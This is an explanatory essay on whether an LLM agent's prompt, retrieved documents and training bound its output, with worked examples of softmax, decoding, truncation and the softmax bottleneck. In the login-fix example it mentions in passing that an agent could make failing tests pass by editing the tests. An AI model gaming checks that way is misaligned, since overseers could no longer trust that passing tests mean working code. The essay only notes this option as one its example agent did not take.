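# Whether prompting, retrieval and preference training bound what an LLM agent can output

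## How an LLM agent produces an output

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Repeating the calculation and adding one piece at a time produces sentences, computer code or anything else people write down. An LLM agent is a language model in a loop with other software. Some of the model's outputs are requests to run a command, search the web or edit a file. Ordinary code carries out each request and returns the result to the model as text. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic LLMs more broadly, as models that reason, act and interact, but the loop makes acting possible.

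People disagree about whether an LLM agent's instructions, retrieved documents and preference training limit what it can output. The answer depends on where each part of the output comes from.

### From context to next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The context is all the text the model takes as input when it computes the next token: instructions, documents, the results of earlier tool calls, and the model's own output so far.

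Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the calculation that follows. The network converts the context into a list of numbers, the vector h. A mechanism known as attention lets information from every earlier position flow into h, so a word from two pages back can affect it. Each token i in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, wᵢ, and a constant, bᵢ. The model's score for that token is

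zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where the dot means that one multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training sets, include every wᵢ and bᵢ. But h depends on the weights and the context together, so neither of them yields a score alone. For that reason the question whether a given word came from the prompt or from the training often has no clean answer.

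Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses.

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works an example with a vocabulary of three tokens. The context is "The dog chased", and the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, with a sum of 11.212. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Other temperatures change the gaps but keep the order:

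| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.864 | 0.117 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.304 | 0.194 |

(Krishnamurthy's rounded figures for "cat" at the other two temperatures, 0.90 and 0.46, do not follow from the formula; the table has the recalculated ones.)

A decoder, a short piece of ordinary code, then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "cat". Sampling instead draws a token at random, weighted by probability. To do this, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. At T = 1, "cat" covers 0 to 0.659, "ball" covers 0.659 to 0.901, and "car" covers the rest. If the computer's random-number generator produces 0.72, the next token is "ball". According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), most LLMs use sampling with a temperature.

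Many decoders remove some candidate tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least p. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also lists grammar-constrained decoding, which keeps only the tokens that leave the output valid in a strict format. Removing implausible tokens matters because the chance of drawing one grows with the length of the text. If they hold 3% of the probability at each step, the chance of drawing at least one in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is practically 1, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

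The chosen token is added to the end of the context, and the model repeats the whole calculation on the longer text. Nothing marks "ball" as randomly sampled, so the model processes it like the rest of the text at the next step. Krishnamurthy similarly remarks that the user's prompt has no special status in the calculation once generation is under way.

### Where the weights come from

Developers set the weights in stages.

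The developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, which Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with good answers. This teaches the model the form of a helpful reply. It can also add knowledge of a field, according to *How do we constrain the behavior of LLMs?*, a chapter overview from the programming book publisher Manning.

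In preference training, people judge which of several answers to the same prompt is better, and the developer adjusts the LLM's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the LLM on the comparisons directly, without a reward model.

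Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with an automatic check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program checks the final answer or runs the tests, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed.

Krishnamurthy writes that RLHF usually uses 100 million to 10 billion tokens, at most a hundredth of the smallest pretraining run in the same account. Most of the text a model learns from therefore comes before preference training, though token counts don't measure how much each stage changes the model's behaviour. Providers update the weights centrally every few weeks or months, and nothing a user types changes them in between.

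### What the prompt and retrieval add

An agent's prompt includes more than the user's message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles its prompt. Codex starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and general instructions. It then adds a notice of what the agent may do on the machine, any instructions that the developer or user has stored, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's message. Each item has a label (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates its priority. The model receives these labels as part of the prompt, so it follows the priorities only to the extent that training has taught it to.

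A prompt can also contain worked examples. A large model will often carry out a new task after seeing a handful of them, and Plaat and colleagues note that this changes none of its parameters.

Retrieval adds text to the prompt that neither the user nor the developer wrote. As Krishnamurthy describes it, a search program turns the user's question into a query, looks for matching passages in an outside store such as a company's files or Wikipedia, and pastes the best ones into the context, usually ahead of the question. The model then computes its scores from the longer context, using the same weights. The passages can add private facts or facts newer than the model's training data, but they can also be irrelevant or wrong, since their quality depends on the search.

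### Two turns of an agent

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the software around the model as a scaffold. The scaffold gathers incoming information into a form the model can process and turns the model's output into actions. Hydari and Iqbal write one pass through the loop as a chain in which the agent's current state leads to an output, the scaffold extracts an action from it, the action produces an observation, and the observation becomes part of the next state.

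Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the loop in its documentation with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. Suppose the file controls how long a login lasts, and a search has already placed one line of the project's documentation in the context: sessions expire after 30 minutes.

In the first turn, the model calls a command-line tool to run `npm test`. The goal and the tool's name came from the prompt. The command came from the model's weights, which encode that programmers usually test JavaScript projects this way. A random draw may also have affected the choice, since on another run the agent might have opened the file before testing anything. The scaffold runs the command and appends the report to the context. Three tests fail, each because a session lasted 60 minutes where the test expected 30. This tool result was in neither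 the weights nor the prompt before the command ran.

The agent spends a turn reading auth.ts and the test file, which adds both to the context as tool results. In the next turn it outputs an edit that changes one number in auth.ts from 60 to 30, and a second call to `npm test`. The 60 and its place in the file came from the tool result. The 30 came from the retrieved line and, independently, from the test report. The grammar of the programming language came from the weights. The agent could also have made the tests pass by changing them to expect 60. Its choice to edit auth.ts instead is harder to trace to a single source, because the retrieved line gives the correct number, the request points to auth.ts, and training has shaped what the model tends to do with such evidence. If the edit includes a comment, its exact wording may depend on random sampling. The tests pass, the model produces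 a message with no tool call, and the loop stops.

Even in this short task, most of the text came from the tools, and measurements on real coding agents show the same. *AttnCompress* (2026) reports that tool results make up 62.6% of the context, the agent's own actions 24.8%, its written reasoning 8.6%, and the task it received 4%. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) puts tool results at about 84% of an average turn, based on preliminary experiments with one agent. These shares don't measure influence, since a single line of instruction can determine what the agent does with all the other text.

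That line can also be lost. A model can process only so many tokens at once, so when a session nears the limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not be preserved. Bolin explains that in an early version of Codex, the model itself wrote the summary, which then became the new input, so the agent continued from its own account of what the user had asked.

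Chance affects agents more than chatbots, because a different token can change the command an agent runs and not just its wording. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents, using three models and two scaffolds, on a standard set of software problems. Success rates based on a single run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Averaging over many problems probably hides some of the variation, since two sets of runs can solve different problems and still have the same success rate.

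Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, still left a standard deviation above 1.5 points. Hydari and Iqbal explain how this can happen. A provider's computers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the machine adds numbers. This changes the rounding, which slightly shifts the tokens' scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse their order, and every later step then starts from a different text. Web pages, databases and clocks also change between runs. The model produces the same output every time if the weights, context, decoder settings, random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) and numerical conditions are all the same, but an operator outside a laboratory rarely controls all of them.

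### The claim

The claim under examination is that an LLM agent can output only what its prompt, its retrieved documents and its preference training make available. People probably name these three because a deployer or developer can adjust them. Manning's overview adds the choice of training data, changes to the base training and code that filters the output. Both are lists of controls, so they can leave out sources of the output. The usual list omits pretraining, which supplied `npm test`; tool results, which supplied the 60 and the line of code that contained it; and chance, which may have decided whether the agent ran the tests or opened the file first.

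## Four meanings of the claim that an agent is bounded

Someone who believes that an agent can output only what people gave it can accept all three additions to the list. People wrote the pretraining text, people built the tools, and chance only selects among options that the rest provides. The widened claim then rests on a short argument:

1. An LLM's output depends only on its weights, its context and chance.
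2. People supply the weights and the context.
3. So the output holds nothing that people did not make available.

Premise 1 follows from how a model computes its next token, if we count the decoder's settings as part of the weights and rounding errors as part of chance. It also holds for agents, because an agent runs the same calculation in a loop, as *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) points out.

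Premise 2 is looser, because nobody writes the weights. People choose the training text and write the training program, which computes billions of numbers that no one could have listed beforehand. Nobody wrote the report of three failing tests in the login example either. The premise is roughly true if "supply" covers everything that people set up, including the tools and the permission to use them.

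The argument fails because "available" changes meaning between the repaired premise and the conclusion. In the premise, people make available the materials and machinery that cause the output. In the conclusion, "available" means that the output's content already existed in some document or some person's head. But a person can provide the causes without having the content. For example, someone who types two long numbers into a calculator has supplied everything that determines their product, but usually doesn't know what the product is.

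### The four readings

Let W be the weights, c the starting context, o everything that tools and other outside sources return during the run, r the random draws, and y the output.

On the causal reading, y is a function of its inputs:

y = F(W, c, o, r)

Two runs with the same four inputs give the same output. The formula does not specify what y is about, whether anyone has seen it before or whether anyone could have guessed it. The formula is true of practically all software, so it is hard to deny and very little follows from it.

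On the possibility reading, the claim means that an output y lies within the set of possible outputs. For a given context and sampling rule, this set is the support, which contains every output with a probability above zero. If the prompt can be chosen freely, it is the reachable set, which contains every output that some permitted prompt can produce from a given starting context. The claim is trivially true of an output that has already appeared, because that output must have been possible. It sets a limit only if someone specifies the set and shows that an output of interest lies outside it.

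On the practical reading, y is in the effective support, meaning that it is likely enough to appear within a realistic budget of attempts. The claim has to state that budget. If an output appears about once in ten thousand attempts, a user who tries twice will probably not see it, but a company that samples a million times can expect to see it about a hundred times.

On the content reading, the supplied material already contains y, or y merely recombines pieces of it. Containment is simple to check in principle by searching the training data, the prompt and the tool results for the text. Whether y counts as a recombination depends on the size of the pieces. If single letters count, every English sentence is a recombination and the claim excludes nothing. If the pieces must be whole paragraphs, any new paragraph a model writes refutes the claim. Anyone who asserts this reading therefore needs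 to specify the unit (phrases, facts, steps of an argument) and explain what "merely" rules out.

"Contain" also has a logical use, in which a set of premises contains everything that follows from it. In this sense, Euclid's axioms contain every theorem derivable from them, including those nobody has derived yet. This use is legitimate in logic, but we can't infer from it what people already had.

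### Four test cases

The table applies each reading to a calculator's product and to three things an LLM might write.

| Output | Causal | Possibility | Practical | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two twenty-digit numbers | True | True; no other output is possible | True on the first attempt | False, though the product follows from the factors |
| Verbatim quotation | True | True | True if the model memorised the passage well | True |
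| Invented citation | True | True | True, often on the first attempt | False of the whole, true of the parts |
| New proof | True | True | Depends on the number of attempts | False of the whole, open for the steps |

There are about 4 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so almost certainly nobody has multiplied a randomly chosen pair before. The calculator involves no chance, and its designers understood every circuit, so causal dependence could hardly be tighter. Yet no document contained the roughly forty-digit product, and nobody knew it, before the calculator displayed it. This case shows that premises 1 and 2 can be true while the conclusion, read as a claim about content, is false. The product was implicit in the factors, but a person can have the factors without knowing the product.

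The claim that an agent is bounded fits best when the model quotes its training data. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warns that users can prompt large models to output specific information from their training data. It cites work that extracted personal details in this way and found larger models more susceptible. All four readings of the claim are true of a quotation, which may be why the example is persuasive. It generalises badly, though, because the model runs the same calculation when it quotes as when it writes something no one has written before.

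Suppose a user asks for a paper on a narrow subject, and the model returns an author, title, journal and year for a paper that doesn't exist. No document in the training data or the context contains that reference, but its parts are all familiar: a surname common in the field, a journal that publishes such work, and the usual words for a title. "Merely recombines" is a fair description here, and the result is new and worthless. The content reading therefore shouldn't be treated as a guarantee. A company may want its agent to cite only documents from its own files, but the agent's dependence on its inputs doesn't ensure that it will.

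A new proof, like the invented citation, arranges familiar parts (symbols, definitions, rules of inference) into a whole that no source contains, but the proof has to pass a check. Most sequences of true mathematical statements prove nothing, so finding the right sequence is a large part of the discovery. If arranging known rules of inference is mere recombination, so is nearly all human mathematics, and "recombination" no longer describes a limit on machines. A more interesting version of the content reading would require every substantial step of the proof to occur somewhere in the training data, perhaps in another field. That could be true of one machine-written proof and false of the next, and only a comparison with the literature would show which.

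### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The confusion between causes and content is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. Turing (1950) quotes her remark that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and her next sentence, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

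Lovelace's limit applied to methods, and people did not have to know the results in advance. In the same notes she pointed out that the engine could evaluate a formula nobody had worked out, provided people knew the series of operations. One of her examples was the moon's motion, where human calculators agreed fully on only 101 of about 295 coefficients. So she would have rejected the content reading, at least for numbers. Her limit fits an LLM poorly, because no engineer knows the series of operations by which a particular set of weights produces an edit to a code file. Developers know how to order only the training. Lovelace could answer that whoever orders the training has ordered what comes of it, but that answer falls back on the causal reading.

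Turing took up two later versions of her objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". His reply shows that tracing work to its author's education isn't enough to deny that the work is original, unless one would say the same of people. It doesn't show that machines originate anything.

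The other version is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing reported that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a hurry. This reply is weak on its own, since a wrong guess about a voltage reflects the guesser's carelessness more than anything about the machine. Turing expected critics to credit the surprise to a creative act in his own mind. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a man, a book or a machine.

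His diagnosis of the mistake is much stronger than his testimony. He suggested that people who think machines cannot surprise us assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Anyone who assumes this will see no value in working out those consequences, and will treat having the inputs as having the outputs. The argument from premise 2 to the conclusion depends on this assumption.

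Elsewhere in the paper Turing gave an example that doesn't depend on anyone's carelessness. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Human choices determined every reply, yet an observer who had only the replies could not predict the next one. An observer who had the program could get the right answer by running it, but needing to run it means the observer didn't already know the answer.

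Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and offered an analogy instead. On Lovelace's picture, a machine given an idea responds briefly and then stops, like a piano string struck by a hammer. In an atomic pile above a certain size, however, one incoming neutron sets off a disturbance that keeps growing. Turing thought that a few human minds respond to an idea this way and produce a whole theory from it, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. An LLM agent has the outward form of such a process, since each output joins the next input, but its text can grow for hours without the ideas in it developing at all.

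### The stochastic parrot

Many people now express the content reading by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot". In the paper that introduced the phrase, Bender, Gebru and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed" in its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, without reference to meaning.

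Most of their supporting argument is about meaning. Training data consists only of linguistic form. People model one another's beliefs and intentions when they talk, but a language model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so the coherence readers find in its text comes from the readers. If this argument is right, it applies equally to a cliché and a valid proof, so it doesn't limit which texts can appear. Output can also be correct without communicative intent, as a pocket calculator's is.

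The definition sets no minimum length for the sequences, so although stitching sounds like a limit on content, almost any text qualifies if a sequence can be as short as a token. Emily Bender, a linguist and the paper's first author, came nearer to the content reading in a February interview (Tech Brew, 2021). She described the system as learning patterns from its training data and reproducing them in use. Whether this limits content depends on what counts as a pattern. The rule for adding two numbers is a pattern, and a system that reproduced it faithfully would give correct answers to sums that nobody had ever written down.

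In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post from May 2026, Bender describes the phrase "stochastic parrots" as one of several attempts to make vivid what language models do when people use them to synthesise text. She also disowns the slogan "AI is a stochastic parrot". Her phrase described a process, and people who use it to predict what that process cannot produce have added a claim of their own.

### Carchidi's argument from stimuli

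The independent researcher Vincent Carchidi makes a more developed case for treating LLMs as bounded. His *Creative Minds Like Ours* (2024) starts from a test that Descartes proposed in 1637 for telling people from machines. Descartes could imagine a machine that uttered words when something acted on its parts, but not one that arranged its words in varied ways to give a fitting reply to whatever it heard, as even the dullest person can. The linguist Noam Chomsky later called this ability the creative aspect of language use.

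Speech is creative in this sense only if it has three features together. It is stimulus-free, meaning that a speaker's surroundings may prompt a remark but do not cause it. It is unbounded, meaning that a person can produce an endless number of different sentences. And it is appropriate to the situation. In this technical sense, small talk over breakfast can be creative, and a theorem that a machine proves on request may not be.

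Carchidi argues that LLMs lack freedom from stimuli. Given an input, a model will produce a likely continuation of it. Unless someone has instructed it otherwise, the model won't decline to generate, alter how it generates or start a conversation. He grants that LLMs are probably unbounded in a weak sense, since they combine words in unlimited variety. He cites an experiment in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced new syntactic structures. He describes LLMs' replies as only functionally appropriate, because developers trained chatbots to meet users' expectations.

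Carchidi's 2026 preprint, *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, extends the argument to agents. Carchidi defines productivity as the power to combine given elements into new structures, and creativity as the use of that power without dependence on identifiable stimuli. He finds that the agent serves identifiable human goals in all eighteen patterns in a published catalogue of agent designs. Some agents infer what a user wants from surrounding data instead of waiting for an instruction. He argues that these data are part of the stimulus, even if the agent acts on them after a delay.

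A developer might start an agent from a random input so that no one's request controlled what it did. Carchidi replies that independence from stimuli is only part of what creativity requires. The action must also be intentional and fitting, as judged by people who do not treat the machine as an extension of themselves, and a random start makes it neither. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which is about moral responsibility, similarly argues that variation from random sampling is neither choice nor authorship. Both are convincing on that point. But a random draw can still lead a model to a sentence that no one has written, regardless of who deserves credit for it.

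Carchidi gives a different answer to the suggestion that people set agents loose and watch what they do. Something close to this happened in January 2026, when Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, launched. Within days the agents had published more than 120,000 posts, including some about forming unions and others about a new religion, "Crustafarianism". Carchidi points out that humans had to register the agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, after which a "heartbeat" function prompted them at intervals to take part. Each post therefore had an identifiable input, which explains why the agents posted, but we would need the owners' instructions to know whether a human also supplied the idea of the religion.

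Carchidi classes an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about unit distances as productivity. He supposes that the model needed several runs, and argues that the successful run depended on its input just as much as the failed ones did, even if the model in some sense understood that the disproof was correct. He also expects LLMs to go on contributing to mathematics, and his thesis is compatible with a model that regularly proves new theorems. Citing him to show that LLMs cannot go beyond what people supplied confuses a claim about causal dependence with a claim about content.

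Even as a causal claim, the argument shows less than it seems to. Carchidi relies on Chomsky's 1959 criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech by stimuli but could identify the stimulus only after hearing what the speaker said. Carchidi rightly observes that anyone can identify an LLM's stimulus beforehand, because it is the prompt. But the prompt lets an observer predict only that there will be an output and roughly what it will concern. A request to disprove a conjecture doesn't reveal the disproof. To learn what the output will say, one also needs the weights, and in practice one has to run the model.

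One objection is that human speech has causes too. Brains are physical, so perhaps people are as tethered as LLMs, by causes that are harder to see. Carchidi quotes the philosopher Georges Rey, for whom human behaviour is as "compelled" as the motion of any machine. Carchidi responds that this assumes what is in dispute, since nobody has identified the causes. He also doubts that complicated internal states would be enough to explain speech. A speaker could say anything, and picks the few words that a listener will recognise as fitting. Carchidi thinks even a complete map of the physiology would leave that choice unexplained, though he does not claim that science could never explain it.

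After his reply, the contrast depends on what people currently know. Engineers can record everything that enters a model, but no one can record everything that has shaped a speaker. The causes of an LLM's output are therefore easier to find, but that is little reason to think a speaker's remarks have none. The question about content doesn't depend on settling free will. If human speech has sufficient causes, then a caused output can be original, and if it has none, a caused proof can still be one that no one had before.

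### Creative products and creative processes

Franceschelli and Musolesi avoid much of this dispute by asking two questions about creativity. The first is whether the product is new, surprising and valuable. They call this functionalist creativity, and one can judge it from the output alone. The second, which they call ontological creativity, is how the product came about and who or what made it. The answers can differ, since shells and leaves can strike people as new, surprising and valuable although no one designed them.

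Franceschelli and Musolesi find that current agents do well on the product. They cite OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which derived a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions, spotting the pattern and proposing a general form. On the process, they find that agents improve on a plain LLM because they can evaluate a draft before returning it and respond to their surroundings, including other agents. But they also find that agents still lack any motivation of their own, do not update their weights from what happens in an episode, and are not intentional agents. Carchidi would agree with most of these limits, and the formula can be new despite them. Franceschelli and Musolesi also observe that the most original outputs tend to follow careful prompts, so the prompt's writer may deserve part of the credit.

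Franceschelli and Musolesi argue for one limit on content, which is that agents cannot yet achieve transformational creativity. The philosopher Margaret Boden used this term for changing a style or theory itself. She distinguished it from combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and exploratory creativity, which finds new ideas within an existing style or theory. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents achieve both of these. They reason that an LLM is a probabilistic model of human language, so whatever it samples stays within what that language already covers. On their account, it can prove new theorems from established premises but cannot form original premises from experience.

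This bound is much narrower than the general claim about agents, and it may be true of present systems. But the argument for it again infers what outputs can contain from what causes them. Training fits the model's probabilities to human text, but that doesn't show that everything the model might produce stays inside existing theories. The first papers on non-Euclidean geometry were also written in ordinary language. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention possible exceptions. Fine-tuning could push a model away from human patterns, and some agents already write new tools for themselves, though the two researchers expect such tools to fill gaps in a field without changing its framework.

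Evidence could in principle decide the matter, but they describe testing for transformational creativity as an open and possibly unsolvable problem. They would accept, for example, a new programming paradigm or an unprecedented artistic style as a sign of it. They don't count the physics formula, because they class it as extrapolation from known cases. Without an agreed way to tell extrapolation from transformation, two people could disagree about whether the same machine-made theory was transformational.

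## Possible outputs and probable outputs

On the possibility reading, an agent is limited only if some output of interest has zero probability. With plain sampling, in which the decoder draws from the model's probabilities without removing any tokens, only strings that are too long have zero probability.

### Why every string is possible

Every term in the softmax formula is e raised to a finite power, which is greater than zero however negative the power. For example, exp(−50) is about 2 × 10⁻²². So every token in the vocabulary has a probability above zero at every step. The probability of a whole output y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the context c and the tokens before it:

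P(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

At every step, each token has a positive probability, including the token that ends the output. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the support contains every string up to the length limit. That includes a proof of any theorem whose proof fits, a flawed proof of the same theorem, and pages of random letters. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that it also includes token sequences that divide words in ways the tokeniser never would.

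Training can't make a word's probability exactly zero, because training changes the scores, and any finite score gives a positive probability. Pretraining also discourages probabilities near zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the penalty for a word that appears in the training text is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model is therefore penalized heavily when a word it had nearly ruled out appears, so it ends up giving every word a little probability.

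If "possible" means only that a model could produce an output, however improbable, then neither pretraining nor preference training makes any output impossible. It is wrong in this sense to say that a safety-trained model cannot produce instructions for a weapon, but this is a weak sense because the output may still be very unlikely.

### How improbable most strings are

If an answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 0.5²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

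To see how long someone would wait for an output with probability p, let E be the expected number of independent attempts until it appears. The first attempt always takes place. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the person is back at the start with E more attempts to expect. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

The result depends heavily on the probability of each token:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 200-token answer | Expected attempts |
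|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 billion |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

At a billion attempts a second, the last row would take more than 10³³ times the present age of the universe.

For n attempts, we can define the effective support as the set of outputs with a probability of at least 1/n, each of which appears at least once on average. Such an output may still not appear in a particular run of n attempts. An output with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once, which researchers report as pass@k when they compare models on problems with checkable answers. When p is small, this chance is about 63% after 1/p attempts and reaches 95% after about 3/p.

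For the practical reading, though, p should usually be the total probability of all the strings that would count as correct, rather than the probability of one exact string. Someone has to decide which strings those are. Suppose the model chooses between two equally probable tokens at each of the 200 steps. It then has 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible answers, each with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If one in sixteen of these answers is correct, a user needs sixteen attempts on average to get a correct one, even though any particular correct answer will practically never appear.

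The probability also depends on the context. If a user pastes the 200-token answer into the prompt and asks for a copy, the answer's probability may rise from 10⁻⁶¹ to nearly 1. An output outside the effective support for one prompt may therefore still be in the reachable set.

### Rules that set probabilities to zero

The decoder and the software around it can make an output strictly impossible, which training cannot do. Some of the rules they enforce limit only the form of the output, and others also limit what it can mean.

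Greedy decoding restricts output the most, because it allows only one for a given context and fixed numerical conditions. This fixes both form and meaning. But nobody has chosen or checked that output, and changing one word in the prompt may change it. It also isn't always the most probable string, since a likely first token can lead to a series of unlikely ones.

Top-k and top-p sampling leave more. Hewitt and colleagues write truncation of this kind as

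p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Z if token i is in the allowed set, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Temperature alone never does this, since it changes the probabilities without making any of them zero. Truncation can remove sensible words. When a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes every other continuation. A story about Donald Duck could not then open with his name.

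Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often this happens. They took 5,261 human-written texts (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports) and checked whether sampling from five open models would have excluded each token. Top-k sampling excluded 18.1% of the human tokens with k = 10 and 8.1% with k = 50. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excluded 8.0%. At that rate, a 200-token passage contains sixteen excluded tokens on average, so unless the exclusions cluster heavily in a few passages, the models could not generate most human passages of that length word for word. The five models have at most about 11 billion parameters, so the rates for large commercial models may differ.

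Truncation usually limits wording more than meaning, because an idea may still be expressible in other words when one word is excluded. It affects meaning when the missing token is a name, a figure or a technical term with no substitute. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that truncation disproportionately excluded content words such as nouns and verbs.

A decoder can instead keep every token above a fixed probability. One such rule cut the excluded share to 4.2%, against 8.8% for top-p sampling in the same comparison. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability under the true distribution of language, but that it must also discard some valid tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that a text-generation library's default settings could apply stricter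 truncation than the setting they had chosen, so operators may also be truncating without knowing it.

Grammar-constrained decoding removes tokens that would break a format such as JSON. If the agent in the login example had to report the session length in JSON, a grammar could guarantee output in the form {"session_minutes": 60}, but it would allow 30 as well as 60, regardless of which is true. A tighter grammar can also restrict what the agent can say. If a field allows only "approve" or "refuse", the agent can't use it to ask for more information, though it can still approve the wrong request. But a free-text field allows any sentence. Similarly, if the grammar for tool calls has no delete command, the agent can't issue one unless another tool runs arbitrary commands.

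Output filters check the text after the model has produced it. A list of banned words blocks only those words, so a paraphrase gets through. A classifier, which is a second model trained to recognise a kind of content by its meaning, can catch paraphrases but makes mistakes. If it misses 1% of the forbidden answers, the probability of getting one on each attempt falls from p to p/100, and the expected number of attempts rises from 1/p to 100/p. In an agent, a filter on the final message cannot stop a command that the agent has already run.

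A length limit excludes every longer string, but it excludes content only when no version of that content is short enough to fit, as with a proof that can't be shortened. An agent can often avoid the limit on a single output by writing a long document to a file in parts. A length limit can also cut off a JSON object before its closing brace, so the grammar guarantees valid JSON only when the output finishes.

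Numerical rounding unintentionally rules out some outputs. In the common 32-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so at T = 1 a token whose score is 104 or more below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero. The random seed also limits outputs, because a 64-bit seed has only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. If every answer starts from a new seed and all other conditions stay fixed, one context can lead to at most that many answers. The two-option example has 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ answers, so almost all of them are impossible on that computer. This limit doesn't depend on the answers' form or meaning, and no user could try enough seeds to notice it.

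### The softmax bottleneck

An operator can switch off truncation or a filter, but not the limit set by the size of the model's output layer. The vector h usually has far fewer entries, or dimensions, than the vocabulary has tokens. Olmo 3 8B, an open model, has 4,096 dimensions and 100,352 tokens. The model computes all 100,352 scores from the same 4,096 numbers, so it can't set them independently and can't express some probability distributions, however it is trained. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

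For example, let h be a single number, and let three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1 for w, with no constants added. Their scores are −h, 0 and h. The third token scores highest when h is positive, and the first when h is negative. The middle token can at best tie with the others, at h = 0. Greedy decoding would therefore practically never output it, but plain sampling would output it with probability 1 / (1 + eʰ + e⁻ʰ), which is at most one third.

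Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved a general version in *Stolen Probability*. The tokens' vectors are points in space, and their convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all. If a token's point lies inside the hull, some token on its surface has a higher score for every h. The proof leaves out the constants bᵢ, but in the tiny model, a large enough constant for the middle token would let it rank first. Demeter and colleagues found that the constants were small in a model they examined.

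They then trained two kinds of small language model and used an approximate method to find the words inside the hull. They recorded the highest probability each word received on the training text, then averaged these probabilities for the top 500 words in each group. In one kind of model with 50 dimensions, the average was 0.004% for words inside the hull and 44.3% for the others. In the other kind, the problem shrank quickly as the models grew, with the average for words inside the hull rising from 0.4% with 50 dimensions to 40% with 200.

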